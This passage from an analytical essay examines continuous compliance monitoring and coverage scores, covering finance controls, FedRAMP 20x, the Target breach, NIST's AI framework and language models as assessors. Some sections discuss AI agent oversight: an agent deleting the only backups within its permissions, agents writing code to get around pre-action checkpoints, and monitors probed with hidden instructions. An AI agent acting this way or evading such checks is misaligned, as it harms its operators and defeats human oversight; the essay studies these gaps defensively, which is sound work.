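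These results favour the advocates, but they are correlations. A company that buys monitoring software in its first years under a new law may also be hiring better accountants, who could explain the difference. The results could also be biased in the other direction, because better monitoring should uncover weaknesses that other companies never notice. The study examined what happens inside companies that monitor themselves, and did not test whether an outsider could rely on the software's output without an auditor.

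### One control from rule to report

A common control in finance prevents one person from both creating a supplier and paying it, since an employee with both powers could invent a supplier and collect the money. Continuous monitoring of this control has seven steps.

1. The company states the control: whoever adds a supplier to its records may not release payments to that supplier.
2. Someone turns the control into a machine-readable rule. For every payment, the user ID that created the supplier record must differ from the user ID that released the payment.
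3. A data feed copies the log of new suppliers and the list of payments every night, and joins them by supplier number.
4. The software applies the rule to the full population, which here means every payment in the feed.
5. One night it finds an exception. User 4471 created a supplier on Monday and paid it $18,000 on Thursday. The software opens a case and sends it to someone outside the purchasing team.
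6. That person finds out whether the supplier exists, tries to recover the money if it does not, and repairs the fault by removing the permission that let user 4471 do both jobs.
7. The software reports how many payments it tested, how many exceptions it found and how long each one stayed open.

This is much better evidence than a written policy on separation of duties. But the rule compares user IDs, not people. It will miss an employee who borrows a colleague's password, two employees who conspire, and anyone who changes an existing supplier's bank details instead of creating a new supplier. In each case the software correctly reports that it tested every payment and found no violations.

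The feed also depends on other controls, such as those that stop staff editing the logs. Klamm, an accounting researcher at NDSU, studied 490 companies that reported material weaknesses in the first year of Section 404. According to the university, companies with IT-related weaknesses reported more material weaknesses and more misstatements than the rest. Automated evidence is therefore least dependable at companies with weak IT controls, whose systems most need checking.

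The second example, from security, is multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company wants every account to use it, so software reads the account list from the central login system each hour and flags any account without a second factor. If 1,188 of 1,200 accounts pass, the dashboard displays 99%.

The company also has 40 old accounts on its VPN, the system for connecting from outside the office. These accounts have no second factor and don't appear in the central list. Including them lowers the score to 96%. Schellman warns about this kind of omission, saying that a company that calls its check fully automated has to cover the VPN, the web application and mobile access.

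The type of second factor also matters. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, calls for passwordless login where feasible, and otherwise for strong passwords with a second factor that resists phishing (*Key Security Indicators*, 2026). A code sent by text message does not qualify, because an attacker can trick a user into typing it into a fake login page. If 300 of the accounts that passed rely on text messages, only 888 of the 1,240 accounts (72%) meet the standard. The hourly test ran without error throughout, and the company could have shown a customer a year of results at 99%.

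A long run of passes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 100 companies have a multi-factor control that does not work. In 80 of them someone has switched off the requirement, and in the other 20 the unprotected accounts are missing from the feed. The first test catches the 80 and passes the 20. If every working control also passes, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. Every daily test for the rest of the year passes the same 20, so the ratio is still 5 after 365 passes. Repetition keeps the result current and quickly reveals a changed setting, but it does not reveal a gap in the feed that was there from the start.

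### Standard formats and inaccurate inventories

In 2011, NIST wrote Special Publication 800-137, the US government's guide to continuous security monitoring. The guide defines "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk. Under its approach, an organisation decides what to measure and how often, collects the data, analyses and reports it, responds to the findings, and then revises the programme. Because the response is part of the programme, a dashboard that nobody acts on is incomplete, even if it updates constantly.

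NIST later developed the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of formats that lets software read security documents. One OSCAL file can list the required controls, another can describe how a system implements them, and others can hold the assessment plan, the results and the problems still to be fixed. An agency could then compare two vendors automatically, or find every system that failed a particular control, without people retyping tables from PDF files. A standard format also makes contradictions easier to find, but a false statement that a control passed can still be valid OSCAL.

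The federal government has tried continuous monitoring on a large scale. The Department of Homeland Security runs the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which uses automated tools on agencies' networks. The tools identify devices and software, compare their settings with what the government expects, and send the results to agency and federal dashboards. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how the programme worked at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration.

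All three agencies had generally deployed the tools and told GAO that they now knew more about their networks, but none had effectively implemented all key requirements. The tools did not count hardware accurately, partly because the contractors who installed them had not always supplied unique identifiers for devices. GAO also found that the agencies were not consistently comparing their settings with federal benchmarks.

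An inaccurate hardware count makes every percentage calculated from it unreliable. If an agency has 1,000 laptops, and the 100 without security updates are also missing from the inventory, the dashboard will show that 100% are up to date. The two problems often occur together, because a laptop that nobody manages is likely to be missing from both the inventory and the update system. GAO's review also shows that a monitoring programme's data can itself need an audit. Three agencies are too few to estimate how common the problem was across government, and the programme has had six years to improve since.

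### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x is the most ambitious current attempt to replace paperwork with machine evidence. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for use by US federal agencies, announced it in March 2025. Under 20x, companies measure outcomes called Key Security Indicators, such as whether the service logs modifications or whether its configuration has drifted from the intended state. The older process, Rev5, had them describe their controls at length in writing.

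During the pilots, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* required companies to state, for each indicator, which resources their software would test, how it would test them and how often, and to describe any checks made by people. *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, another set of FedRAMP pilot rules, required companies to treat both a failed check and a failure of the checking process as security vulnerabilities. Treating process failures this way prevents a common dashboard error, in which a test that has stopped running looks like one that has found nothing.

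The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and drew 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP had time to review only 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second, for services that need more security, received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP announced in *Propelling Change* (25 June 2026) that 20x was no longer just a pilot. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027.

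FedRAMP certification has four classes, from A, the entry level, to D, the most demanding. FedRAMP (2026) sets the minimum evidence for each class, and FedRAMP also estimates what certification costs. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted the certifications as of 3 November.

| Class | Approximate cost | Automated methods per indicator | History of results | Outside assessment | Certifications under 20x |
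|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under $10,000, given an existing SOC 2 report | Optional | Optional | A recent one under another scheme, such as SOC 2 | 7 |
| B | $100,000 | At least 1 recommended | Recommended | Every year | 12 from the pilot |
| C | $200,000 | At least 2 | 6 months | Every year | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | Not yet available | At least 4 | 18 months | Every year | None; due by August 2027 |

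Only Perplexity, an AI search company, had received full Class C certification, but nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. 20x is too new for anyone to know whether services certified this way suffer fewer breaches. A service that has not been running long enough to have the six months of history listed in the table can still get its first certificate by having the measuring tools in place and agreeing to meet the requirement.

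Requiring two automated methods is sensible because one may catch what the other misses. To check multi-factor login, for example, one script could read the settings and another could try to log in with only a password. But the rule sets only the number of methods, so two scripts that read the same incomplete list of accounts would seem to satisfy it.

Some indicators are also hard to automate usefully. Many require a company to "persistently" review something, such as its logs or its incident procedures. Software can confirm that a review took place, but not that the reviewer paid attention. One indicator requires companies to regularly review and demonstrate executive support for security, and a Class C company needs two automated methods for that too. Those methods would probably measure little more than meeting attendance or spending.

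Outside assessors remain central. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), Classes B, C and D all require a yearly assessment by a firm that FedRAMP recognises, though FedRAMP can do the assessment itself in extremely rare cases. The assessor has to do both verification and validation, which FedRAMP illustrates with a firewall. Verification means checking whether the company has put in place the blocking rules it described, and validation means checking whether the firewall is actually blocking traffic, for example by looking at figures for what it blocked and let through. The two checks roughly match the distinction between presence and effectiveness. FedRAMP states in its guidance for assessors that documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works", and in its rules it tells them to inspect the underlying code where appropriate instead of relying on screenshots.

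Perplexity also had an outside assessor, the compliance firm 360 Advanced (2026), which announced its role in a press release. So in the leading example of machine-generated compliance evidence, an outside firm is supposed to inspect how the machine works.

### What carries over to AI agents

Part of the approach transfers easily to agents. A company can check every hour whether an agent's credentials have expired, whether its policy file matches the approved version and whether its log is still receiving entries. Like a login requirement, these settings have known correct values. The evidence mode of Microsoft's toolkit already collects some of them, and a company could run it on a schedule.

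An agent's actions are harder to test because there is often no correct value to compare them with. Suppose a company allows an agent to delete unused files to save money, and the agent deletes the customer database's only backups, which nobody had opened for a year. Every call was within the agent's permissions, so a monitoring system that tested all of them against the written policy would report full coverage and no exceptions despite the loss.

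Many other harms, such as the emailed customer table, come from combinations of permitted steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that governance should apply to the whole sequence of an agent's actions, which they call its path. Ordinary access control cannot catch such combinations because it checks only who is acting and what kind of action they want to take.

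In their framework, each policy is a function that runs before the agent's next action:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The output is meant to be the probability that the action would break the policy. To combine n policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate

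v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

and the system uses v to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask a person. One of their sample policies deals with leaks. It keeps track of the most sensitive data the agent has read and divides that sensitivity level by the highest possible level. If an agent has read a customer table rated 4 out of 5 and then tries to email someone outside the company, the policy returns 0.8. If a second policy returns 0.5 for the same email, v is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9.

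This would fix a gap in Microsoft's toolkit, which would let the email through. However, a compliance report would be claiming too much if it quoted v as a measured probability. The 0.8 comes from a sensitivity label that somebody assigned, not from an observed rate of leaks among such emails. The formula for v also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. If the two policies respond to the same underlying problem, the true probability could be as low as 0.8. Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem, and their paper is conceptual, with no experiments. They expect most practical policies to be simple yes-or-no rules, for which neither difficulty arises.

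Timing also matters more for agents than for suppliers or login settings. A nightly test is frequent by auditing standards, but an agent making 2,000 calls an hour could take 48,000 actions between tests. Kaptein and colleagues therefore prefer checks that run before each action, because checking the log afterwards can detect a violation but cannot prevent it. Advance checks work only if every action has to pass through the checkpoint, and an agent that can write and run code may find a way around it. They also treat this problem as unsolved. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may have no checkpoint, only the logs the vendor provides.

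Another AI model can watch the agent for harms that no rule anticipates. Huang and colleagues propose a platform in which a monitoring agent examines what the working agent plans to do and probes it for weaknesses, while another model looks for compliance problems and feeds into an automatic kill switch. A model might well flag deleting the only backups as harmful even though no rule forbids it.

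Kaptein and colleagues insist that policy functions be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same decision. Otherwise an auditor can't rerun a decision to confirm the log, and the tests lose the consistency that advocates count among their main advantages. Kaptein and colleagues do allow a company to treat the AI monitor's opinion as one more recorded step and apply fixed rules to it. That makes the decision reproducible but doesn't show how often the opinion is right. Measuring that requires staging harmful plans, including some with hidden instructions aimed at the monitor, and counting how many it catches.

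### Whether the machine's report ever stands alone

Finance and federal security have used continuous monitoring for years, but in both, the monitored organisation's own report is not normally enough. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor gives an opinion on the financial controls as well as the accounts. Smaller listed companies are exempt from the opinion on controls, but an outside auditor still examines their accounts, and their executives can face prosecution for knowingly certifying a false report. Federal agencies have dashboards, but the law also requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security programme every year, usually under its inspector general.

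FedRAMP 20x relies more heavily on machine evidence than either. Its lowest class comes closest to self-reporting, since a company can be certified without a new outside assessment. But the company must have passed an assessment under another scheme within the past 12 months, typically a SOC 2 audit covering a period of operation. Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), providers publicly share details including the name of their current assessor and the date of their next report, neither of which is on Microsoft's badge.

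Between annual assessments, though, agencies rely on results from the company's own software, supported by an outsider's examination of the tests. The pilot rules required an independent assessor to examine the validation process, with the findings included unmodified. In its recap of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) listed assessors' review of the validation code among the practices that significantly sped up its own reviews. Such review is an efficient use of an auditor's time because catching one flaw, such as a login test that ignores the VPN, lets the company correct thousands of future results.

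How thoroughly assessors do this is less certain. FedRAMP reported that assessors in the pilot were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. Code also changes between annual visits, so a review completed in January is weak evidence about a test the company rewrote in March. For that reason, the pilot rules required companies to track significant changes to their validation processes.

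## The case that coverage scores measure checkboxes, not risk

Monitoring software can test every payment, login or tool call and still test for the wrong things. Critics of checkbox compliance therefore worry more about companies turning a checklist into a score than about how often they check it. They make four claims, for which the evidence is uneven: the score ignores how serious each item is, it favours items that are easy to count, it becomes less informative once companies aim for it, and it makes readers less careful.

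### How a list becomes a misleading number

The claim about seriousness is arithmetic. A set of controls reduces a company's expected yearly loss by

p₁L₁e₁ + p₂L₂e₂ + … + pₙLₙeₙ

where, for each risk, p is the expected number of incidents a year, L is the loss from each one, and e is the share of that loss the control prevents. A coverage score uses none of these numbers.

Suppose an online shop's agent faces ten risks. Nine are nuisances that each have an expected cost of $10,000 a year. The tenth is a leak of the customer database, with an expected cost of $910,000 a year. A shop that perfectly controls the nine nuisances gets a coverage score of 90% but removes only 9% of its expected loss, while a shop that perfectly controls only the leak scores 10% and removes 91%.

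Weighting the items would fix this, but the weights require estimates of p and L, and few companies have reliable ones for AI agents. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) separates two tasks that people often confuse. Risk assessment identifies possible harms and estimates their likelihood and severity. Evaluation tests whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. A coverage score does neither, although readers may think it does both.

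The second claim is that a manager with a month to raise the score will start with the quickest items. Writing an AI policy might take an afternoon, and finding out whether a stranger can talk the agent into leaking data might take weeks, but each adds one item to the total.

The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This applies to a coverage score once it matters to customers. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tended to break down when monetary policymakers relied on them for control.

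Suppose that before anyone asks for a compliance score, 80% of careful companies would get a high one, compared with 20% of careless companies. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Customers start to demand high scores, and the careless companies install whatever the checklist requires. Now 95% of careful companies and 76% of careless ones score high, and the ratio falls to 1.25. Average scores have risen a lot, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a company is careful. This can happen without anyone lying, so it is a different problem from fabricated SOC 2 evidence.

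Michael Power, a British accounting professor, described a similar process in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors usually can't judge directly whether a lecture was good or a treatment wise, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking quality. The organisation responds by producing records for auditors to examine. Power argued that this checking can become a ritual that reassures outsiders but gives them little information about the work.

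Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In decoupling, a separate office handles the audit and everybody else carries on as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, as when teachers spend their time documenting lessons instead of preparing them. Microsoft's toolkit makes decoupling very easy because it can give a 100% score without examining an agent. An example of colonisation would be an engineering team that adds logging to raise its score and postpones a difficult test of how the agent handles hostile emails. Power's book is an interpretation of a social change, though, and contains no estimate of how often either happens.

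The last claim, that a high score makes readers less careful, is plausible but has the least evidence. A customer who accepts a badge instead of a live demonstration is relying on weaker evidence. To show that badges cause harm this way, someone would have to compare customers who saw a badge with similar customers who did not, and count the checks each group skipped.

### Target's certificate

Target, the US retail chain, is the best-known example of a company that passed its assessment shortly before a data breach. In September 2013, an outside assessor found that the part of its network that handled payment cards complied with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose on merchants. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified that this meant the company had met about 300 separate requirements (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate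 Hearing 113-531*).

Thieves entered the network about two months later. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses.

1. The thieves apparently sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor, and stole the login it used for billing and project management on Target's network.
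2. They entered the network on 12 November and moved from its edge to the cash registers. Nobody has established exactly how.
3. Between 15 and 28 November they tried out card-stealing software on a few registers. By 30 November they had infected most of them.
4. On 30 November they installed a second program to send the card data out. Target's intrusion detection system raised urgent alerts, and did so again when the thieves upgraded the program on 2 December. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed the system to delete such programs automatically.
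5. For the next two weeks, the data flowed to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia.
6. The Justice Department told Target about suspicious card activity on 12 December.

The thieves who breached Target took the details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people. Target had reported $248 million in costs by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

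Target's detection system was installed, running, and caught the attack. An automated check of whether it was installed or running would have passed on every day of the theft, because the failure came after the alert. Mulligan testified that Target's systems recorded more than a billion events a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred for staff to review. One relevant alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and staff may have taken it for a false alarm.

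The thieves' way in also shows how much a coverage score depends on which systems it counts. The standard required two-factor login for remote access to payment networks. Target's billing system for suppliers was not technically part of the payment network, and according to a former manager, Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second factor. The assessment covered the network with the card data, but the thieves reached that network through an adjacent system.

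### The card industry's reply

The card industry said that the standard was sound and that companies were failing to follow it. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, told the same hearing that Visa had yet to see a breach at a company that was fully compliant when it happened. Bob Russo, who ran the council that maintains the standard, compared it to a rule about locks. The standard tells a company to put a lock on the door, he told eWeek, but "it's up to you to actually lock the door". (He was speaking before the facts about Target were known.)

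Richey had made the same argument in 2009, after breaches at the payment processors Heartland and RBS WorldPay. Computerworld reported that Visa had just removed both firms from its list of compliant companies. If Visa decides after a breach whether the victim was compliant, it is very hard to count any breach as evidence against the standard.

Investigators may also find a lapse wherever they look. Suppose a careful merchant meets each of 300 requirements on 99.5% of days, and the lapses are independent. It would meet all 300 on only about 22% of days, so investigators who arrived on a random day would find at least one lapse about 78% of the time, whether or not there had been a breach. To show that lapses cause breaches, Visa would need to inspect similar unbreached companies just as thoroughly and find fewer lapses.

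Richey may still have been right, since many breaches start with basic mistakes. But her defence of the standard does not help banks and customers, who see only the certificate and cannot tell which certified companies still match their assessments. Visa's *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (2015) acknowledges that most of the large US merchants that suffered breaches had already completed validation, but that their "environment did not reflect what was assessed".

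Target's case proves that a company can pass a 300-item assessment and suffer an enormous breach within months. To show that passing was worthless, one would need to compare the breach rates of certified merchants with those of otherwise similar uncertified ones.

### How much of NIST's framework software can check

Target at least had an outside assessor. Assessment software can score only what it can observe. NIST did not intend its AI framework to be a checklist, and a sample of the 72 subcategories shows that some would work badly as checklist items.

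| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | Can software test it? | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4 | Monitor the system's behaviour in production | Mostly | Compare the monitoring records with an outside count of actions |
| Manage 3.2 | Monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance | Mostly | Identify the model version in use and rerun a fixed set of tests |
| Measure 2.1 | Document test sets, metrics and testing tools | Mostly | Confirm that the documents exist and match the tests that ran |
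| Govern 1.6 | Keep an inventory of AI systems, resourced according to risk | Partly | Search for unlisted agents, but not judge whether the resources fit the risks |
| Measure 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience | Partly | Run known attacks, but not rule out new ones |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Partly | Calculate error rates by group, but not decide which groups matter or what gap is acceptable |
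| Manage 2.4 | Be able to switch off a misbehaving system, with responsibilities assigned and understood | Partly | Trigger and time a shutdown, but not tell whether the night shift knows it may order one |
| Govern 2.2 | Train staff and partners to do their jobs in managing AI risk | Hardly | Count completed courses |
| Govern 5.1 | Collect and use outsiders' feedback on the system's effects on people and society | Hardly | Count the comments received |
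| Measure 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal decisions | Hardly | Check that the form works and time the replies |
| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it | Hardly | Confirm that somebody recorded a decision |

Sorting the rows took judgement, and another reader might move one or two. The sample also favours variety, so it does not estimate the share of the whole framework that software can test.

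Software can find something to count in every row, including the last four. A company could truthfully report that 100% of its staff finished a training course, and this would look like coverage of Govern 2.2. To learn whether the training worked, somebody would have to give an employee a realistic incident and watch how they responded.

Even the easier rows are less reliable than they look. El Filali and Bedar point out that NIST asks for documented tests under Measure 2.1 but does not specify what would be sufficient. A company that documented three trivial tests could therefore pass an automated check.

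Manage 1.1, which covers the decision whether to deploy, is arguably the most important item in the sample. A company that decides not to deploy a dangerous agent avoids every risk of deploying it, yet this item is one of 72 subcategories and makes up only 1.4% of a coverage score.

Coverage scores leave out some risks. *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington (Bhaladhare, 2026), compared NIST's framework with an OWASP list of ten risks for language model applications, which is separate from the agentic list. Three of the ten had no dedicated NIST subcategory: leaks of the system's hidden instructions, weaknesses in the databases a model searches for relevant text, and runaway use of computing resources. A company could satisfy all 72 subcategories without specifically addressing any of these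 three.

### A test with planted faults

Web accessibility is a cleaner test of automated checking because its rules are much more specific than NIST's and developers have worked on automated checkers for many years. In 2017 the UK's Government Digital Service built a web page with more than 140 deliberate accessibility faults and ran a range of automated checkers on it. The best tool found about 40% of the faults, the worst found fewer than 20%, and all of the tools combined missed 29%.

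The testers knew how many faults the page had because they had planted them, whereas a company checking its own website doesn't know the total. If an owner had fixed everything the best tool reported, that tool would have given the page a clean result while about 60% of the faults remained. An automated checker can easily detect that an image has no description for blind users, but it has much more difficulty detecting a wrong description, such as "company logo" on a photograph of a fire exit.

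The tools are now nine years old, and a page packed with faults is unlike a normal one. Newer checkers that use AI can probably recognise the mislabelled fire exit, and the trial's method would still be a good way to test whether they can.

Overstating what automation can do may also be illegal. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which sold an AI-powered plug-in for websites. According to the FTC, accessiBe claimed that the plug-in could make any website comply with the main international accessibility guidelines, and the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC's order bars the company from making such claims without evidence. A settlement is not a court's finding, but a vendor that promises "100% coverage" of an AI risk framework could face a similar complaint.

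### 195,000 questions, none on evading oversight

AI developers also report total scores on large question sets known as benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how well popular benchmarks cover the risks that the EU wants developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the EU-listed capabilities and tendencies that the question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

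| What the EU list includes | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

A developer could truthfully report nearly 200,000 test questions without testing whether its model can evade human oversight. The large counts are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most questions in the top row come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and count because a wrong answer is a kind of false statement. Prandi and colleagues put coverage of loss-of-control risks at 0.4%, or 844 questions. Of those, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

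The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gaps. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a test they list both OpenAI and Anthropic as using. Developers commission specialised, often confidential, tests for some of these dangers, so the study describes only the best-known public tests. Prandi and colleagues warn that large totals create a false sense of security, but they did not measure how anyone reacted to the totals, only the questions themselves.

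### Language models as assessors

Language models might extend automated checking to items that need judgement, because they can read a policy and assess whether it meets a requirement. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, in areas such as credit scoring and exam supervision. Their instructions steered about two-thirds of the excerpts towards breaking a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training and ten language models then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

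The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the legal experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651, and one credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. These figures do not show that the model was better than the experts, because the two scores come from different formulas and the median of three people's ratings is easier to match than one person's, since it smooths out individual quirks.

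The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. Its ratings were 0.74 points too high on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.23 points too low. A company that chooses its own AI assessor could therefore gain almost a full point on a five-point scale by choosing o3 mini over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its overrating but made its ratings less accurate on the other measures.

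All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones probably read better, but the test measured only reading. If a document states that a person reviews every rejected loan, the model and the lawyers both assess that statement, and neither checks whether the reviews happen. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documents to the model that will grade them.

Bhaladhare built a complete AI auditor and ran into some of these problems. The auditor asked about 30 controls, read uploaded evidence and scored each control's maturity from 0 to 5. Bhaladhare tried it on three fictional organisations, which produced 90 scores, and two people independently scored the same controls. They agreed with each other on 65 of the 90 (72.2%), and the model agreed with their combined view on 73 (81.1%).

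Here too, the model had the easier target, because it counted as agreeing if it came within half a point of the average of the two human scores. When one person gave a 3 and the other a 4, the model could give either score and count as agreeing. The published results are also inconsistent. In one place, 29 of the 30 controls at the fictional bank score 4 and the remaining one scores 5, but elsewhere two of the bank's governance controls score 1. These problems make it hard to know how much to rely on the 81.1% figure.

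Agreement with people is a poor measure of a model's accuracy when the people are too trusting. For two controls at the least mature organisation, the only evidence was an undocumented claim. Both people gave each control a 3 because the claim was specific and sounded plausible, while the model gave each a 1. The comparison counts these scores as errors by the model, but an auditor who wants documented evidence would probably agree with them.

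However, confident answers still raised the model's scores. It gave 0 out of 5 when an organisation admitted it lacked a control, 1 for a bare "yes", and up to 2 for a "yes" that named a document and described how far the work had progressed. An organisation could therefore average up to 2 by answering all 30 questions in that last way, without uploading any documents. The middle organisation, which did submit documents, averaged 2.2.

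Companies may also hold back the evidence that best shows whether their controls work. Bhaladhare notes that they could be reluctant to upload incident reports or the results of simulated attacks because of the legal and commercial risks. An automated assessor may then have to base its score on the policies and diagrams that companies are willing to share.

### What a partial check is good for

Defenders of checklists can accept most of this and still want to use them, because many failures are ordinary omissions. Visa's list of causes behind large merchant breaches includes poorly separated networks, weak application testing and inadequate monitoring. A checklist can remind a busy team of these with little effort.

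The card industry also has an example of a simple checklist item that worked. From 2006 Visa campaigned for merchants to stop storing the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe. By March 2013, according to Richey's testimony, all major merchants had confirmed that they no longer did. This one yes-or-no question dealt with a serious risk, because thieves cannot steal data from merchants who don't store it. Criminals then turned to stealing card data in transit, and the thieves at Target copied it from the registers' memory as customers paid. The item was still worth having, but it did not protect against this newer kind of theft.

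The accessibility trial can also support the defenders. A tool that finds 40% of the faults in a few seconds is very useful, provided its owner says that it finds only 40%. The same is true of Microsoft's command. "All ten components loaded on 3 December, and nobody has tested whether they stop an attack" is an accurate and useful report. It contains more information than "Grade: A", although the grade sounds better.

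Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a format that would force a report to state its scope. For a deployed agent D, the scope is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is how much the agent does without a person, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The full profile adds the evidence and where it came from, minimum standards, an expiry date with a list of changes that would void the profile, and who issued it.

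Suppose a loan agent may check an applicant's credit history and fill in the application, but needs a person's approval before it saves anything. Its profile would be wrong if the agent's login let it transfer money, if a listed control was missing from the running system, or if the approval log showed people clicking "yes" without looking. A new model or a new tool could void it. Hsu and colleagues also give no profile to an agent that fails any minimum safety standard, however well it does otherwise.

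This avoids the worst feature of a coverage score, which is that nine small successes can hide one large failure. The format is still a working draft, though, and a company could define the scope so narrowly that the claim would be true but useless, although a customer could at least see that it had done so.

### Whether scores predict incidents

The dispute is partly empirical. Researchers could record the coverage scores of several hundred deployed agents and count the serious incidents over the following year. They would have to compare agents with similar powers and amounts of use, since an agent that makes payments all day has more chances to cause harm than one that summarises meetings.

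If 10% of low-scoring deployments and 5% of high-scoring ones had a serious incident in a year, the study would need about 435 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers should not rely on companies to report their own incidents, because companies with good monitoring find more of them. Staged attacks by outsiders, or losses that a bank or insurer can confirm, would be fairer measures.

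Insurers may be in the best position to test whether coverage scores predict losses. Peter Beshar of Marsh & McLennan, an insurance broker, told the hearing on Target that applying for cyber insurance makes a company compare itself with industry standards. An insurer that keeps those applications can match them with later claims. Once enough companies insure AI agents, it could do the same for them and test each item separately. If, say, three of the ten items predicted nearly all of the difference in losses, customers should ask about those three and ignore the total.

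If high scorers had as many incidents as comparable low scorers, it would be hard to justify showing the score to customers. If they had half as many, customers would have a good reason to ask for it, even if nobody knew which control was responsible. Goodhart's law would still apply, because careless companies would also get high scores once customers began to demand them. Researchers would then have to repeat the study.

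## The case for reports that outsiders can check technically

Advocates of cryptographic attestation want a compliance report to carry a proof that a stranger could check with a short program.

The 200 hypothetical teams using Microsoft's toolkit illustrate what this could add. In strict mode, 150 teams passed, and 120 of those (80%) had working controls. Suppose 40 of the 50 teams that failed edited the evidence file to pass. Then 190 teams would pass, and a pass would raise a customer's confidence that a team's controls work only from 60% to 63%. Proof that the file came unedited from the live deployment would restore that confidence to 80%. It could not raise it further, because the test itself would be no better and 30 teams with bad controls would still pass it honestly.

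### Hashes, signatures and chains

A *hash function* such as SHA-256 computes the kind of fingerprint that Microsoft puts in its attestation. Changing one comma in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Software makes a *digital signature* by combining a file's hash with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but the file's contents may still be false.

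Signatures can also become less reliable with age. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, so a company that must keep audit records for ten years would be wise to sign them using those standards. Post-quantum signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one of them, HAWK, but does not affect any production system.

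In a *hash-chained log*, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash. A toy version that readers can check by hand multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new payment, and keeps the last three digits. The table applies this rule to four payments by an agent, starting from a hash of zero.

| Entry | Payment | Original hash | Hash if payment 2 becomes $95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $214 | 214 | 214 |
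| 2 | $950 | 584 | 729 |
| 3 | $62 | 166 | 661 |
| 4 | $381 | 527 | 872 |

Suppose an employee changes the second payment from $950 to $95. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 gets 729, not the recorded 584. If the employee replaces 584 with 729, the mismatch moves to entry 3. But an employee who controls the whole log can recompute every hash, producing a log that ends in 872 and is as consistent as the original.

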